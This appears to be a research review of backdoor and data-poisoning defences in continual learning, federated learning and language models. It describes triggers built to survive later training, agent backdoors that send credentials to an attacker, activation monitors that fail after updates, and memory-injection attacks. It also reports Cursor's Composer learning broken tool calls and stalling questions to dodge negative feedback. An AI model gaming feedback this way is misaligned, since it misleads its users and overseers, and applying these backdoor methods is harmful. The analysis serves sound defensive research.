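Because of this cancellation, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the gradient test is a feature test. In their plot, gradient scores separate suspect images better than feature distances do, but the two scores use different features, because the gradient score includes the new module's output. Both the filter and the recovery step depend on triggered images having unusual features.

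### Eleven other methods

Lin and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, CIFAR-100 split into ten and Tiny-ImageNet split into twenty. At test time, the model was not told which task an image came from. In every task, 5% of the images were poisoned. The three attacks were an ordinary white patch, Guo and colleagues' attack on stable neurons, and Gao and Liu's anchored attack. Lin and colleagues compared their system with five continual learners that store examples, two defences against inputs altered at test time, and four backdoor defences, all with the same kind of pretrained backbone.

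Across the nine combinations of attack and dataset, the attack success rate against the new system was at most 1.2%, and the system's clean accuracy was at least 90.9%. With the patch on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 0.07% and clean accuracy was 90.94%, compared with 93.20% when all the training data were clean.

The learners that store examples gave much less consistent results. The table shows the success rate of the white patch.

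| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13.1% | 45.1% | 28.2% |
| DER++ | 33.6% | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| ER-ACE | 52.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GEM | 47.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| A-GEM | 14.2% | 44.9% | 46.5% |
| Lin and colleagues' defence | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.15% |

A single success rate for replay would mean very little, because the results varied with the learner, the dataset and the attack. Against the patch attack, ER-ACE was the most vulnerable of the five learners on CIFAR-10 and almost immune on the other two datasets, while A-GEM showed the opposite pattern. The number of poisoned images per task, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for the other datasets, can't explain why the two learners' rates moved in opposite directions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the patch succeeded against ER-ACE 1.0% of the time and the stable-neuron attack 68.1% of the time.

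### How far to trust the comparison

Each figure in the main comparison comes from one run, and some look wrong. A defence that only fine-tunes the model scored 39.2% on clean CIFAR-100 data and 74.4% when the data contained patches, but poison doesn't normally nearly double a model's accuracy. Two methods also have the same clean accuracy (54.17%) and attack success rate (43.91%) in one test, which suggests a copying error. These problems weaken the comparison with other methods more than the result for the proposed defence, which had an average attack success rate of 0.08% in three further runs on CIFAR-100 with the patch.

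The new system also made six passes through the data, or five plus a final one with the recovered images, while the other methods were set to make one. The extra passes probably aren't the main reason for its low attack success rate, because the rate on CIFAR-10 was still 0.45% with only one warm-up pass. But the other methods might have been more accurate with more training.

The main trial may also have barely tested the clustering. In a diagnostic experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker's target was class 0, which belongs only to the first task. If the main trial also used one fixed target, every poisoned image in the later tasks had a label from outside its task, and step 1 would catch all of them by checking the label. On CIFAR-100, the clustering would then matter in only one of the ten tasks. An attacker who chose a target from the current task would always pass the label check.

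Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the clustering. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the centres of the clean and poisoned features in a class, with $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ bounding how widely each group spreads. The proof assumes that

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_p\| > \sigma_c+\sigma_p$$

and concludes that, with enough images, the two clusters match the clean and poisoned groups. But it shows only that the estimated centres stay apart, and individual images can still end up in the wrong cluster. Suppose the features lie along a line, both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and their centres are 2 apart. About 16% of each group then lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Real features have many dimensions and may separate better, but the guarantee doesn't establish that they do.

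If the backbone has a backdoor, it may already place triggered images among those of the target class, leaving no separate cluster for the filter to find. The filter would also miss a task like the one in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, where every image in a class was blurred. The task-to-task detector in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* might detect that case, because it compares whole tasks instead of images within a class. Lin and colleagues accept that a trigger with more natural features could evade their filter, and they didn't test an attacker who adapts to it.

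### The price of filtering

Filtering lowers accuracy if it removes clean images that the model needs. Lin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 with the white patch by adding the parts of their system one at a time.

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 55.68% | 3.22% |
| Filter and warm-up passes | 61.78% | 1.19% |
| Filter, warm-up and recovered suspects | 90.67% | 1.47% |
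| All of these and prototype routing | 90.21% | 0.07% |

On these figures, discarding the suspect images greatly reduces clean accuracy. Recovering some of them raised clean accuracy by 29 points and the attack success rate by only 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues explain that the filter had removed many clean images that were hard to learn.

Their other test of the same components contradicts this. Averaged over three runs, the complete system reached 91.16% with recovery and 91.36% without it, so discarding the suspects did not lower the score. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The three-run test kept prototype routing in both versions, while the first three rows of the table used the most confident module. Modules trained only on filtered images may give high confidence to images from other tasks, and the recovered suspects might correct that. Prototype routing would make the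 correction unnecessary.

A test of the acceptance threshold on CIFAR-10 also suggests that recovery adds little to the full system. Clean accuracy was above 94% at the strictest settings, which accept the fewest suspects, and between 92% and 94% at looser ones. Attack success rose to 2.7% at the loosest setting. So filtering in this system could lower accuracy by anywhere from 0 to about 29 points, depending on how the system uses the filtered data.

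The three-run test shows what the main components contribute. With separate modules but no filter, the model preserved its old knowledge and clean accuracy was 89.9%, but the attack still succeeded 27.5% of the time. With the filter but no separate modules, attack success fell to 0.1%, but the model did not preserve its old knowledge and accuracy was only 35.0%.

Umer (2023), in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, avoided discarding images. The defender trains the model on a clearly visible random pattern, a decoy meant to overpower the attacker's faint one. This is meant to make the model classify even triggered images correctly, so the defender doesn't need to find them or know the target class or what the trigger looks like. The 2024 journal version reports considerably better robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for learners that replay stored or generated images. But the method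 relies on the attacker keeping the trigger faint to avoid detection, and a visible trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, might be as strong as the decoy. Part of the backdoor could also remain in the weights, because the decoy is meant to outweigh the trigger rather than erase it.

### Filters that leak

A filter that misses a few poisoned images may be good enough for one task but not for a system that trains continuously, because the misses accumulate. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this backdoor leakage. In federated learning, devices called clients send a central server their updates but not their data. Suppose each round involves 100 clients, three of them malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious updates. On average, 0.15 malicious updates get through per round, or about 180 over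 1,200 rounds.

Wang and colleagues found that when 3% of clients were malicious and training went on for long enough, the attack success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tested. *FLIP* (2022) compares a single attack with a continuous one on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum, an established filter, cut the single attack's success rate from 80% to 4%, but the continuous attack's only from 85% to 62%. *FLIP*'s defence reduced the rates to 8% for the single attack and 17% for the continuous one.

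Wang and colleagues propose training two models. The main model learns from every client, including the malicious ones, so it acquires the backdoor. A shadow model starts from scratch, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops training early. Early stopping helps because a rare backdoor takes longer to learn than the ordinary task. With 3% malicious clients, accuracy on handwritten digits reached 99% while the attack still succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first, so the filter has to reduce the malicious share before early stopping can work. At test time, the defence uses the main model's answer unless it is the label that the defender believes the attacker is targeting, in which case it uses the shadow model's answer.

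With 15% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time on the digits, compared with at least 98.7% under the other defences. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with at least 75.8% under the others. Protection weakened as the share of malicious clients grew, and at 45% the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time on CIFAR-10.

This study also tested the defence while the data changed. Lin and colleagues' trial changed the data only by moving from one set of classes to the next. Here, four of the ten digits became ten times rarer partway through training. With 15% malicious clients, the system kept 99.7% accuracy and held the attack success rate to 1.0%. Using the shadow model for every answer worked worse, because it had been trained on too few of the rare digits. The test changed how common the digits were but not what they looked like.

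Natural variation between clients was a bigger problem for the defence. In one test, each client had digits from different writers, as in the original collection. With 15% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time when clients sent the server their average features for the target label, and 57.2% of the time when they sent only one average over all their images. In the second case, honest clients differed so much that the malicious ones no longer stood out. This is direct evidence that ordinary variation can hide an attack, and that it does so better when the defender receives less detail.

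This defence would be hard to apply to a continual learner. Wang and colleagues require good performance only on current data and distinguish their problem from continual learning, which must also preserve old skills. Their shadow model can restart whenever the data for the target label change because it doesn't have to retain anything it learned earlier. A continual learner that restarted would have to relearn tasks whose data are gone. *FedBAP* (2025), a newer federated defence, reports attack success rates that stay low and steady throughout training, but results from one dataset, even over many rounds, don't show that a model would still perform well on old tasks.

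### Unlearning as repair

If poisoned examples get past the filter, the defender has to remove their effects from the trained model. Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Most research on it concerns privacy, as when a patient asks for their records to be deleted, but the same methods could remove what a model learned from poisoned examples.

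Zhu and colleagues, who tested how readily cleaned models relearn a backdoor, describe backdoor removal as deliberate forgetting. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks learned in sequence. To work, the repair must overlap as much as possible with the backdoor task and as little as possible with the clean task. Their method therefore alters clean images to imitate the unknown trigger while preserving what each image shows, and trains the model to resist these changes. They report that it nearly eliminates the backdoor and that attack success stays low after attempts to reactivate it. The defender needs a small set of clean images, which is easier to get for a downloaded model that has learned one task than for a continual learner that has learned ten.

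Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, measured how much deleted and retained knowledge overlap in a continual learner. They scored each weight twice, by how strongly it affects the error on the data to delete and on the data to keep. During deletion, their system freezes weights that matter only for the retained data, except in a later repair step, and resets those that matter only for the deleted data. The reset weights made up only 0.06% of the network. About 10% of the weights mattered for at least one of the two kinds of data, so less than 1% of the weights in use served the deleted data alone.

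Nearly all the deletion therefore has to happen in shared weights. If $g_f$ is the direction that raises the error on the deleted data fastest and $g_r$ is the same for the retained data, the system moves the shared weights along

$$g_\perp = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

As with the restricted repairs of shared features, a small step barely changes the error on the retained sample, but it removes less when the two directions overlap. If $\varphi$ is the angle between them, the error on the deleted data rises by only $\sin^2\varphi$ times as much as it would without the correction, which is 19% as much when $\cos\varphi = 0.9$. Larger steps can still damage retained skills, and so can a step of any size if the retained sample is unrepresentative.

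The method largely failed to delete part of a class while keeping the rest. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the deleted subclass was 50.0% in one network and 74.3% in another, compared with 23.3% and 24.0% for networks retrained without those images. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass uses almost the same weights as the class it belongs to. A backdoor resembles a subclass in that triggered images carry the same label as real images of the target class, but the experiments didn't include a backdoor.

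A model can also have low accuracy on deleted data and still carry detectable traces of it. Vahedifar and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell, example by example, that a model had once trained on deleted images. One method left accuracy on those images only five points above that of a retrained model, but the test scored 89 on a scale where 50 is chance. Their own method left accuracy 26 points above the retrained model's, but the test scored only 55. A defender who checks only accuracy could therefore choose the deletion method that leaves more traces.

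### Whether a deletion lasts

Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, tracked deleted tasks through later training. They gave models random sequences of up to 30 requests, each to learn a new task or unlearn an old one. Standard unlearning methods need data, so these models had a replay memory. When a task was unlearned, the system removed its examples from that memory.

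Adhikari and colleagues found that unlearning one task damaged others, which they call spill, and that accuracy on unlearned tasks later rose again, which they call relapse. In one sequence, accuracy on the first task recovered under nearly every standard method, even though the memory no longer contained its images. They attribute the recovery to later tasks that resembled the unlearned one.

The table shows the results after 15 requests on CIFAR-100. Each task has ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. Spill is the average total change in accuracy over all the other tasks after a deletion, and relapse is how much a task's accuracy changed after it was unlearned. Both are in percentage points.

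| Method | Accuracy on retained tasks | Accuracy on unlearned tasks | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 66.6% | 44.9% | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| BadTeacher | 61.8% | 14.6% | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| SSD | 43.3% | 10.0% | 30.0 | 5.8 |
| SCRUB | 29.5% | 10.1% | 28.0 | 0.5 |
| UnCLe (their method) | 62.7% | 10.0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

SalUn preserved the retained tasks best, but it removed little of the unlearned ones. Accuracy on its unlearned tasks changed by only 9.2 points after deletion, so most of the accuracy that remained must have survived the deletion itself. SCRUB and SSD removed the unlearned tasks but did a lot of damage to the others. BadTeacher's relapse figure, an average change of 23.6 points, counts falls in accuracy as well as rises. It must include large falls, because accuracy on the unlearned tasks ended at 14.6%.

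UnCLe uses a second network to generate a separate set of weights for each task. To unlearn a task, it trains this second network to produce random weights for that task and the usual weights for the others, which requires no old data. Unlearning also freed capacity for new tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the retained tasks was 55.2% with unlearning and 50.5% without it. But UnCLe can delete only whole tasks, so removing a backdoor from one class would also remove the other nine classes in its task.

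Further deletions can undo earlier ones. *CATA* (2026) reports that a model partly recovered unlearned classes after processing later unlearning requests. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes the same effect and finds that accuracy on the retained data falls as deletions accumulate. Removing one suspect batch after another could therefore make a model lose useful knowledge and still let an old fault return.

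These experiments deleted ordinary classes, tasks or examples, and a backdoor may behave differently. Later clean tasks can resemble a deleted task, but they don't contain the attacker's trigger, so they should be less likely to teach the model the attack again. But revisiting the attacked task strengthened a backdoor in the *BadGCL* experiments. To test a repair, researchers would need to measure the attack success rate and accuracy on the old tasks after each of several later tasks.

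A mathematical guarantee could reduce the need for such tests. Certified unlearning methods guarantee how thoroughly they remove the influence of chosen data from a model, and *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) adapts two of them to continual learning. The method that uses only gradients needs almost no extra storage but harms the model's performance more. The other also uses the curvature of the error and harms performance less, but the defender has to store more information during training, before knowing which data is poisoned. The paper combines the two methods to reduce the storage needed.

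Using a separate network for each task gives a simpler guarantee, because the defender can discard the network for any one task. Adhikari and colleagues measured 63.1% accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 tasks with this design, slightly more than UnCLe's 62.7%. However, the design needs extra weights, and what the system learns from one task can't help with another.

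## Evidence from language models and systems in service

Researchers have tested language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights for similar weaknesses. These models are far larger than most of the image networks in the earlier experiments, and their developers usually train them in long stages rather than on a sequence of tasks with new classes. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed at a task or that people prefer. Each stage changes the weights from the previous one, often without the earlier data, so a backdoor from one stage has to survive the next, much as in continual learning.

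### How deployed models learn

Few language models in service learn from one day to the next. According to the Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, learning largely stops at deployment, and when a user corrects a mistake, the developer tends to patch the prompt. The weights usually change when a developer releases a new version or adapts someone else's model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 by putting Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, through more pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who adapts another company's model inherits whatever the original weights contain.

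Cursor also updates models from live use. In September 2025, it described a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company called this unusual and wrote that most other providers release new models every few months. In March 2026, it described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, with a new version every five hours, a rate of about 1,750 a year. Continual learning is also sold outside language models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes machine-vision software with a feature for adapting to changes in a factory.

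Most language models receive a few large updates, so the practical question is whether a backdoor survives those. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether one would survive the hundreds of small updates that Cursor's models receive.

### Clean training weakens ordinary backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code. Standard safety training often failed to remove these backdoors, which persisted most in larger models and in models trained to reason privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than other safety training, especially in smaller models.

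Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran a much larger study of how language models acquire backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't weaken the attack.

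For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, which is a problem for defences that depend on the poisoned share. If 0.00016% were the share of examples, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require a squared distance of about 3.75 million $\sigma^2$, compared with $120\sigma^2$ at a 5% share.

Souly and colleagues tested persistence by planting a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison across batches. In a separate run, they added five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, which takes 143,000 batches in all. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm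 of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon stopped. A defender who tested such phrases would have found fewer signs of the backdoor in the updated model, even though the attack had become weaker.

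Fine-tuning on enough clean data worked better. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training directly against the unwanted output took fewer examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero. A defender can do this only if they know the unwanted output, which may be realistic for harmful answers but not for an unknown command that an agent runs on someone's computer.

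### Two rounds, with and without replay

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested a setting closer to continual learning. They planted a backdoor in models of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights that made them refuse to classify a film review as positive or negative when the trigger was present. The first round of clean fine-tuning used the same task. The second taught the models programming and mathematics while replaying clean reviews. The table gives attack success for the largest model.

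| How the attacker planted the backdoor | At release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Trigger optimised to survive updates | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As in the image experiments, ordinary backdoors mostly faded, but an attacker who prepared for later training could prevent this. The rise from 4% to 17% suggests that the first round suppressed that backdoor rather than erasing it.

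Cui and colleagues then repeated the second round without replay, a direct comparison that the image studies of replay lacked. The most persistent backdoor succeeded 67% of the time without replay and 100% with it, even though all the replayed examples were clean. Accuracy on clean reviews was 81% without replay and 88% with it. Freezing part of the network also kept the attack at 100%, with 95% accuracy on reviews, but the model then solved only 10% of the programming problems instead of 46%. In this case, both methods preserved the attack along with the old task.

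Replay didn't protect every backdoor. In the model with 1 billion weights, the success rate of the trigger optimised only to work at release fell from 77% to 29% during the second round, even though the system was replaying clean reviews and its accuracy on them stayed at 94%. Replay seems to have protected only the backdoor that the attacker had tied closely to the clean task.

A short calculation shows what "tied closely" means. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the backdoor's error, $g_c$ the gradient of the error on clean data, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. After one clean step, the backdoor's error is approximately

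$$L_b(w') \approx L_b(w) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

The clean step also lowers the backdoor's error if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The earlier formula for flat regions left out this term because it was derived for a backdoor whose error is already at its lowest point, where $g_b$ is zero.

Cui and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.60 between the two gradients for their persistent trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one. In the smallest model, the first round left the persistent attack at 100% and reduced the ordinary one to 70%. This only partly supports the explanation, which implies that clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too, since its cosine was also positive. But the formula describes a single small step, and they took their gradients at the network's last layer rather than over all its weights.

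### Agents that inherit a backdoor

A backdoor matters more in an agent, which can run commands and edit files. Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents in which a particular comment in a program made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, ran 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs. The table shows how often it and a version the attacker had prepared for later training worked afterwards.

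| Weights in the model | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the weakening, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the trigger's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Six more successes in 100 inputs could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they have not established whether the increase would recur.

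Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 52% chance of at least one success. But a fixed copy of the same model would have obeyed every time, so the updates helped the defender considerably against this attacker.

The prepared attack started with a stronger backdoor and with gradients that conflicted less with clean training. The attacker prepared it on separate examples of similar work, so its advantage didn't depend on seeing the developer's data. But planting the backdoor reduced the number of standard programming problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A buyer who knew how well the clean model performed would have noticed the drop.

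In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed the poison earlier, in pretraining. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents through three clean stages: fine-tuning, training on people's preferences and reinforcement learning. Right after pretraining, the attack hardly worked because the models didn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, which made the backdoor usable. A scan before fine-tuning could have missed the danger, as with the hidden backdoors in image encoders that Jin and colleagues studied.

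With a trigger that can occur naturally, a file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning and 92.7% after all three stages. These figures count a request as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 tries. A rate of only 8% per try on every request would give

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32} = 93\%$$

so they can't be compared directly with Zhan and colleagues' figures, which allow one try. With a rare string as the trigger, the final figure was 10.5%, which would require only about 0.35% per try.

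In these tests the final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. The other studies don't show the same trend. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor lasted best in the middle-sized model. In Cui and colleagues' study, the fixed trigger still had a 70% success rate after the first round in the smallest model but 0% in the largest. The studies differ in when the attacker acts, what the backdoor does and how much clean training follows, so it is too early to predict from size alone whether a backdoor will last.

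After the poisoning, Cui and colleagues tested two rounds of clean updates, Zhan and colleagues two stages, and Hu and colleagues three. None of them followed a backdoor through hundreds of small updates from live feedback or let the attacker add more poison along the way, so their experiments don't directly measure what would happen in a system like Cursor's.

### Detectors that go stale

Some defenders monitor a language model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and flags harmful requests, for instance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from a diagnostic tool into safety monitors, which can take less computation than having another language model read the full text. But a probe learns where one version of the model represents harmful requests, and an update can move that representation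 even if the new version distinguishes harmful from harmless requests just as well.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on models with 2 and 7 billion weights, updated the models in 12 ways, and applied the old probes unchanged to the updated models. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

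The kind of update mattered most. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, caused a large drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning through adapters caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. The target also mattered, as the next table shows for all 12 updates combined.

| What the probe detects | Cases with a large drop | Median change in share caught, at 1% false alarms |
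|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −11.7 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | 8% | −3.3 points |

A defender who looked only at AUC could underestimate the loss. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but at a strict false-alarm limit the typical probe caught ten fewer of every hundred positives.

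*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on four models of 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them to versions that developers had fine-tuned heavily, either to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry partly explains why the change was so small. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, the old probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups, or 82% at 35°.

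The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for the refusal probe, the one that rarely went stale. Tsatsos found little loss on a second collection too, but he didn't test a probe for personal information, Duan's most fragile case. A probe can also perform about as well after an update as before it without being very good. On the second collection, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

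Reinforcement learning may disturb probes less than fine-tuning does. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. That would fit Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning left backdoors largely intact. An update that barely changes the model's features would leave both the defender's probe and the attacker's backdoor working, though neither study measured both in the same model.

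### What it costs to refit a detector

According to Tsatsos, retraining a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples and the new model's activations for them. When Duan retrained the probes in 42 stale cases, this typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the model and the old probes were misreading it.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The defender runs the same prompts through the old and new versions and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $\phi_{\text{new}}(x)$ back onto the old ones. The old probe $h$ then computes

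$$h\big(A\,\phi_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

This repaired all 111 stale cases. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, but the two most fragile probes recovered almost all of it. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The defender has to keep the old version of the model, or at least its activations for the chosen prompts. Duan ranks repairs by how many labels they need but doesn't report how much money or computing time they take.

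Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid refitting probes altogether. Their probe uses the angles between an input's activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples. These angles may stay similar when the activations change. After an update, the defender runs the reference examples through the new version once, without labels. These probes degraded less than standard ones when the model changed, and many worked on a different model. But the transfer sometimes failed even though the new model still clearly represented the property the probe was meant to detect, so a defender would have to check the result.

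Checking takes labelled examples, and a system with a new version every five hours would have to repeat the check nearly five times a day. Duan partly addresses this by predicting from the old model which probes are most likely to fail and checking those first.

None of these tests involved a probe for backdoors or an attacker who chose the update. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Tsatsos summarises. They used a direction in the activations to detect triggers in deliberately backdoored models. The same direction worked on backdoored models with other hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not across base models. The study compared separate models, so it doesn't show how long such a detector would keep working as one model is repeatedly updated.

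### Live systems that learned the wrong thing

During live training, Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative feedback and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account. The case shows that live feedback can push a deployed model's weights in an unwanted direction even without an attacker. However, unlike a good backdoor, this behaviour was visible in ordinary use.

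Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions for this training, so a single attacker would supply a tiny share of them. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a tiny share isn't reassuring in itself. But their poisoned examples showed the model exactly what to write, whereas a user of a live system can only reward or reject the model's output. No experiment described here tested that kind of influence.

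The best-known attack on a live system was on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Some of the messages were text that Tay had repeated on request, which requires no learning, and Microsoft didn't say in its explanation whether the conversations had changed any weights. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a system that learns in public, but it doesn't do much to show whether changing weights, replay or shared features make such a system harder to defend.

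Spam filters face the same pressure every day because they learn from users' reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts over a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. His account doesn't establish how far the filter's accuracy fell or how Google's model stored the false reports.

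In a 2008 experiment, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. SpamBayes scores a message by how often its words have appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It has no replay memory and no learned features for later tasks to share. The experiment is not evidence that updating a filter makes it harder to defend, because a filter trained once on the same messages would make the same mistakes.

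### Stored notes that act like poison

Many agents keep their weights fixed but store notes about past conversations and add them to later prompts. An attacker who gets a false note among these can influence the agent for as long as the note remains. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used untrusted content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and these instructions affected later conversations.

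The effect resembles that of a poisoned replay memory, but the false note influences the agent when the agent reads it, not through training. The model hasn't changed, so a scan of the weights would find nothing and a probe wouldn't go stale. Repair is also easier in principle, since the defender can read the notes and delete the false one without retraining. Deleting it ends the influence unless the agent has already copied the false information into other notes, or a developer has used the affected conversations to train the next version.
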